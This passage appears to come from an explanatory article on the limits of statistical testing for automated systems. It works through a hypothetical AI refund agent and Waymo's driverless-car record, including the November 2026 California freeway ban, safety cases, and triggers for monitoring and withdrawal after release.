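| Failure rate to rule out | Clean record needed | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 requests | 3,000 requests | 7 hours at the refund desk |
| One in 100,000 requests | 300,000 requests | 30 days at the refund desk |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3,400 years for one machine |
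| One in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years for one machine |

The refund agent can decide 3,000 requests within a working day, but experts who spend a minute on each would need 50 hours to mark them. Checking the shop's stricter limit, of one in 100,000 for payments of more than $100 that it doesn't owe, would take 5,000 hours of marking. The marked requests also have to resemble the agent's future work.

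A system must be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. An agent with an error rate of 0.05%, half the shop's limit, has only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 requests without an error. The shop can plan a longer test that allows some errors, with about 4,700 requests if it allows one error or 6,300 if it allows two. It should choose the length beforehand, because an agent that isn't good enough will probably pass eventually if the shop keeps extending the test until the results are good enough.

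### Why testing can't show a rate of one in a billion

Running 10,000 copies of a machine at once would shorten 340,000 years of testing to 34, which is still too long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered two alternatives. Engineers can extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls as programmers fix faults, but when failures are very rare, the next one takes too long to appear. Engineers can also multiply the failure rates of several versions of a program, but this is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that at such low rates would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

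Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If observers start with no real idea of the failure rate and then see t hours without a failure, the chance of a further T hours without one is t/(t + T). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion.

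Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this kind of arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 500 years to drive. Fleets are now far larger, so the times are out of date, but the mileages still hold for that death rate.

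### Evidence that can supplement testing

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Suppose they believe, from experience with similar programs, that a program has a 90% chance of being free of serious faults and a 10% chance of containing one that causes a failure about once in 1,000 runs. After 3,000 clean runs, the chance that it contains the fault drops to about 0.55%, and the expected failure rate is about one in 180,000, far lower than testing alone could show. But the result depends on the 90%, which is a judgement, and on how often the fault would cause a failure. If the fault caused a failure only once in 100,000 runs, 3,000 clean runs would be almost no evidence that the program was free of it. Littlewood and Strigini argued that engineers can be strongly confident in an extremely low failure rate after testing only if they were nearly that confident before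 it.

Once engineers have formally proved that one part of a system meets its specification, they can concentrate their testing on the rest. Failures can still come from a mistake in the specification or from the interface between a proven part and an unproven one.

Simulation makes it easy to find a bad system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track. It had only six of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Simulation can also start from rare events instead of waiting for them. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and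 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, those crashes began with human mistakes, and driverless cars make different mistakes. A simulation also can't show how a car handles a closed lane unless it includes one.

In a staged release, a system is given more freedom as it passes each stage. Before companies can apply for deployment in California, they must test their cars with a safety driver and then without one, for 50,000 miles at each stage for light vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash show only that a car crashes less than once in about 17,000 miles. Human drivers on city streets have a police-reported crash about once in 250,000 miles. The stages can therefore detect a system as bad as Autoware.Universe but not one that is several times worse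 than a person. They also expose the public to a system before anyone has established that it is safe, although a small first stage limits the harm.

A safety case combines such evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which claim has the weakest support. The refund agent's case might include a proof that the code calculates amounts correctly, fault-injection tests showing that a lost reply never causes a second payment, and 3,000 marked decisions showing that the model applies the policy. It would also need an argument that the test requests resemble future ones.

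Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and treats its crash statistics as a later check on that decision. The main objection to safety cases is that developers write them and have an incentive to look for favourable evidence. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Independent reviewers can help, especially if the developer has to state in advance what findings would refute each claim.

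### Wrong answer keys and software updates

Errors in a benchmark's answer key limit what it can measure. If 0.5% of its answers are wrong, a perfect agent will appear to make 15 errors in 3,000 decisions, five times the shop's limit. Experts can recheck every case in which the agent disagrees with the key, which takes little time when there are few of them. This removes the false alarms but doesn't catch cases in which the agent and the key make the same mistake. If that happens in one decision in 1,000, the agent could reach the shop's limit while the benchmark shows no errors.

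An update creates a different problem, because the earlier test covered only the old system. Suppose the shop has processed 100,000 refunds correctly when its provider replaces the model. If the new model misreads one courier's tracking page, and 1% of requests involve that courier, the error rate could jump from almost zero to 1%.

Instead of starting again, the shop can run the new model on 10,000 old requests whose correct decisions it knows, without paying anyone, and look only at the decisions that changed. If 50 changed, experts can mark them in under an hour and work out whether the update made decisions better or worse on that sample. The comparison doesn't cover kinds of request that weren't in the sample. It also works less well for cars, because the other drivers in a recording can't react to what the new software does.

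### Waymo's crash record

In September 2026 Waymo published crash data for its cars in five metropolitan areas. By the end of June, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts implied by the published figures, assuming the human rates are exact.

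| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The first row has the widest interval because it implies only three Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58, and luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

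The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group. Driverless-car companies have had to report even tiny scrapes, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. To make the counts comparable, the researchers read the reports on 736 incidents and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 0.32 times that of human drivers (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

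The study supports Waymo's general claim, although its judgements were subjective and it covers less than a fifth of the miles in Waymo's latest release. Teoh and colleagues also note that the injury figures are biased because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to be hurt. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen about as much as injuries.

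Another criticism is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that the comparison is useful but say that beating the average driver doesn't make a car "safe". Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects more strongly, calling the human standard unlivable.

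A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans instead compared Waymo with New York's ride-hail drivers, and claimed that Waymo's rate of fatal and serious crashes was 1.5 times theirs. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, replies that one crash makes up a third of the evidence. In that crash, a Tesla doing 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light and pushed one of them into a stopped, empty Waymo. If the claim rests on three crashes, as this implies, the true ratio could be from about 0.3 to 4.4. That range is too wide to show whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous than ride-hail drivers.

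That crash killed someone in another car, so Waymo can't use Kalra and Paddock's calculation for a record without deaths, even though it has almost reached their 275 million miles. With one fatal crash, the upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles they started from. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical comparison of fatalities.

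Waymo's record also combines many versions of its software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT points out that the cars may now behave differently from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo responds that combining versions is normal in road-safety research and that recent miles make up most of the total. If it counted only the miles since an update, it would need 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that the new version was no worse than human drivers. At five million miles a week, that would take about three weeks. A similar test for deaths would take more than a year, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

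### The freeway order of November 2026

Both comparisons leave out freeways. Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025, and on 18 May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones. Dent (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* that Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled more than 3,800 cars in June. Potter wrote in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. Waymo began gradually resuming freeway rides in late July.

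The corrections didn't solve the problem. Citing the recall documents, Rivers reports that Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic.

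On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market but kept operating on other streets.

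On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering its whole fleet. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways while it works on a correction. The second concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo had finished the update for this second problem on 6 November.

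Waymo called the freeway episodes largely isolated and said nobody was hurt, but eleven incidents without a collision are weak reassurance. Even if the incidents were independent, they would be consistent with up to a 24% chance that the next one ends in a collision, which could involve pedestrians.

Crash statistics could not have revealed this problem, because there were no crashes. Even if there had been, the average injury rate might hardly have changed. Suppose closed lanes account for one mile in 1,000, and a car is 100 times as likely to injure someone there as elsewhere. Road workers would face 100 times the usual risk, but the car's overall injury rate would rise by only about 10%, so an 82% reduction compared with human drivers would become 80%.

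So the DMV's order and Waymo's statistics are compatible. The statistics average harm over a particular mix of roads, but a regulator also has to ask whether a known failure keeps happening in a condition the company could avoid. This failure had returned after a recall meant to correct it. The best argument against the order is that some passengers will travel by human-driven car instead, which may be more dangerous. Settling that would require comparing freeway crash rates, and Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too small for a comparison.

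### Monitoring after release

Operators need signals that appear before anyone is hurt.

| Signal | Refund agent | Driverless car | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Wrong payments that customers or banks report | Crashes and injuries | Arrives late, and some people don't report it |
| Random checks | Experts mark a sample of released decisions | Staff review a sample of recorded trips | Misses rare failures |
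| Near misses | Payments that the last check blocked | Entries into closed lanes, emergency braking | Shows only the kinds somebody thought to record |
| Requests for help | Share of requests escalated | Questions to remote staff per mile | Can fall because the system has become overconfident |

Incident counts must be divided by a measure of use, such as miles driven, because a fleet that doubles in size will have twice as many incidents at the same rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found a slight upward trend in the number of driverless-car incidents and a slight downward one in incidents per mile, though neither was statistically significant. The rate is also rough, because the incidents came from several places and the mileage only from California. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that US rules require companies to report crashes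 but not miles, and that Waymo is the only company running driverless cars that volunteers enough data to calculate a rate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the insurance institute's president says the present system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

Total miles is also too broad a denominator for some failures. For failures at closed lanes, the useful denominator is the number of closures the cars encountered. If these failures were counted per mile, any fix would look successful in a month without roadworks.

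An operator should set its triggers for withdrawal before release, while it isn't under pressure to explain away an incident. One kind of trigger is an error rate. Suppose the shop checks 1,000 released refunds a day and stops the agent if it finds five or more errors. An agent with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would cause a false alarm about once every nine months. If the rate rose to five in 1,000, the shop would stop the agent after about two days on average.

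A rate trigger is too slow for severe failures, so a single event should be enough to trigger a stop. The shop could stop all automatic payments after one double payment, because according to its safety case the payment key makes this impossible. One double payment shows that the safety case is wrong somewhere, however good the average is. The same applies when a failure returns after a fix. If Waymo had stopped freeway driving after the first entry into a closed lane in October, it would have prevented most or all of the other ten incidents. Stopping after one event would be harsh for minor faults, since a large fleet will always have some incidents, so operators should reserve this rule for failures that could kill someone or cause losses they can't reverse.

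Some changes to the system or its surroundings, such as a new model version, a new refund policy or a new type of road, should also send the system back to an earlier stage of release, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Withdrawal can be limited to certain driving conditions. California kept Waymo off freeways but let it continue on city streets, where the evidence for its safety is much stronger. Cruise, a former competitor, by contrast lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to the California State Assembly. A limited withdrawal is reasonable only if the cause of the problem is confined to the conditions the operator gives up. The recall over traffic directions raises some doubt that Waymo's problem is confined to freeways, since its cars also had trouble with temporary human instructions at ordinary junctions.

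The operator also needs a test for returning to service. The DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with closed lanes, and no entries, to show that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. It can collect these encounters without passengers or much added risk, because it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The encounters would have to include different layouts, weather and times of day, and if Waymo changed the relevant software halfway through, it would have to justify counting encounters from before the change.
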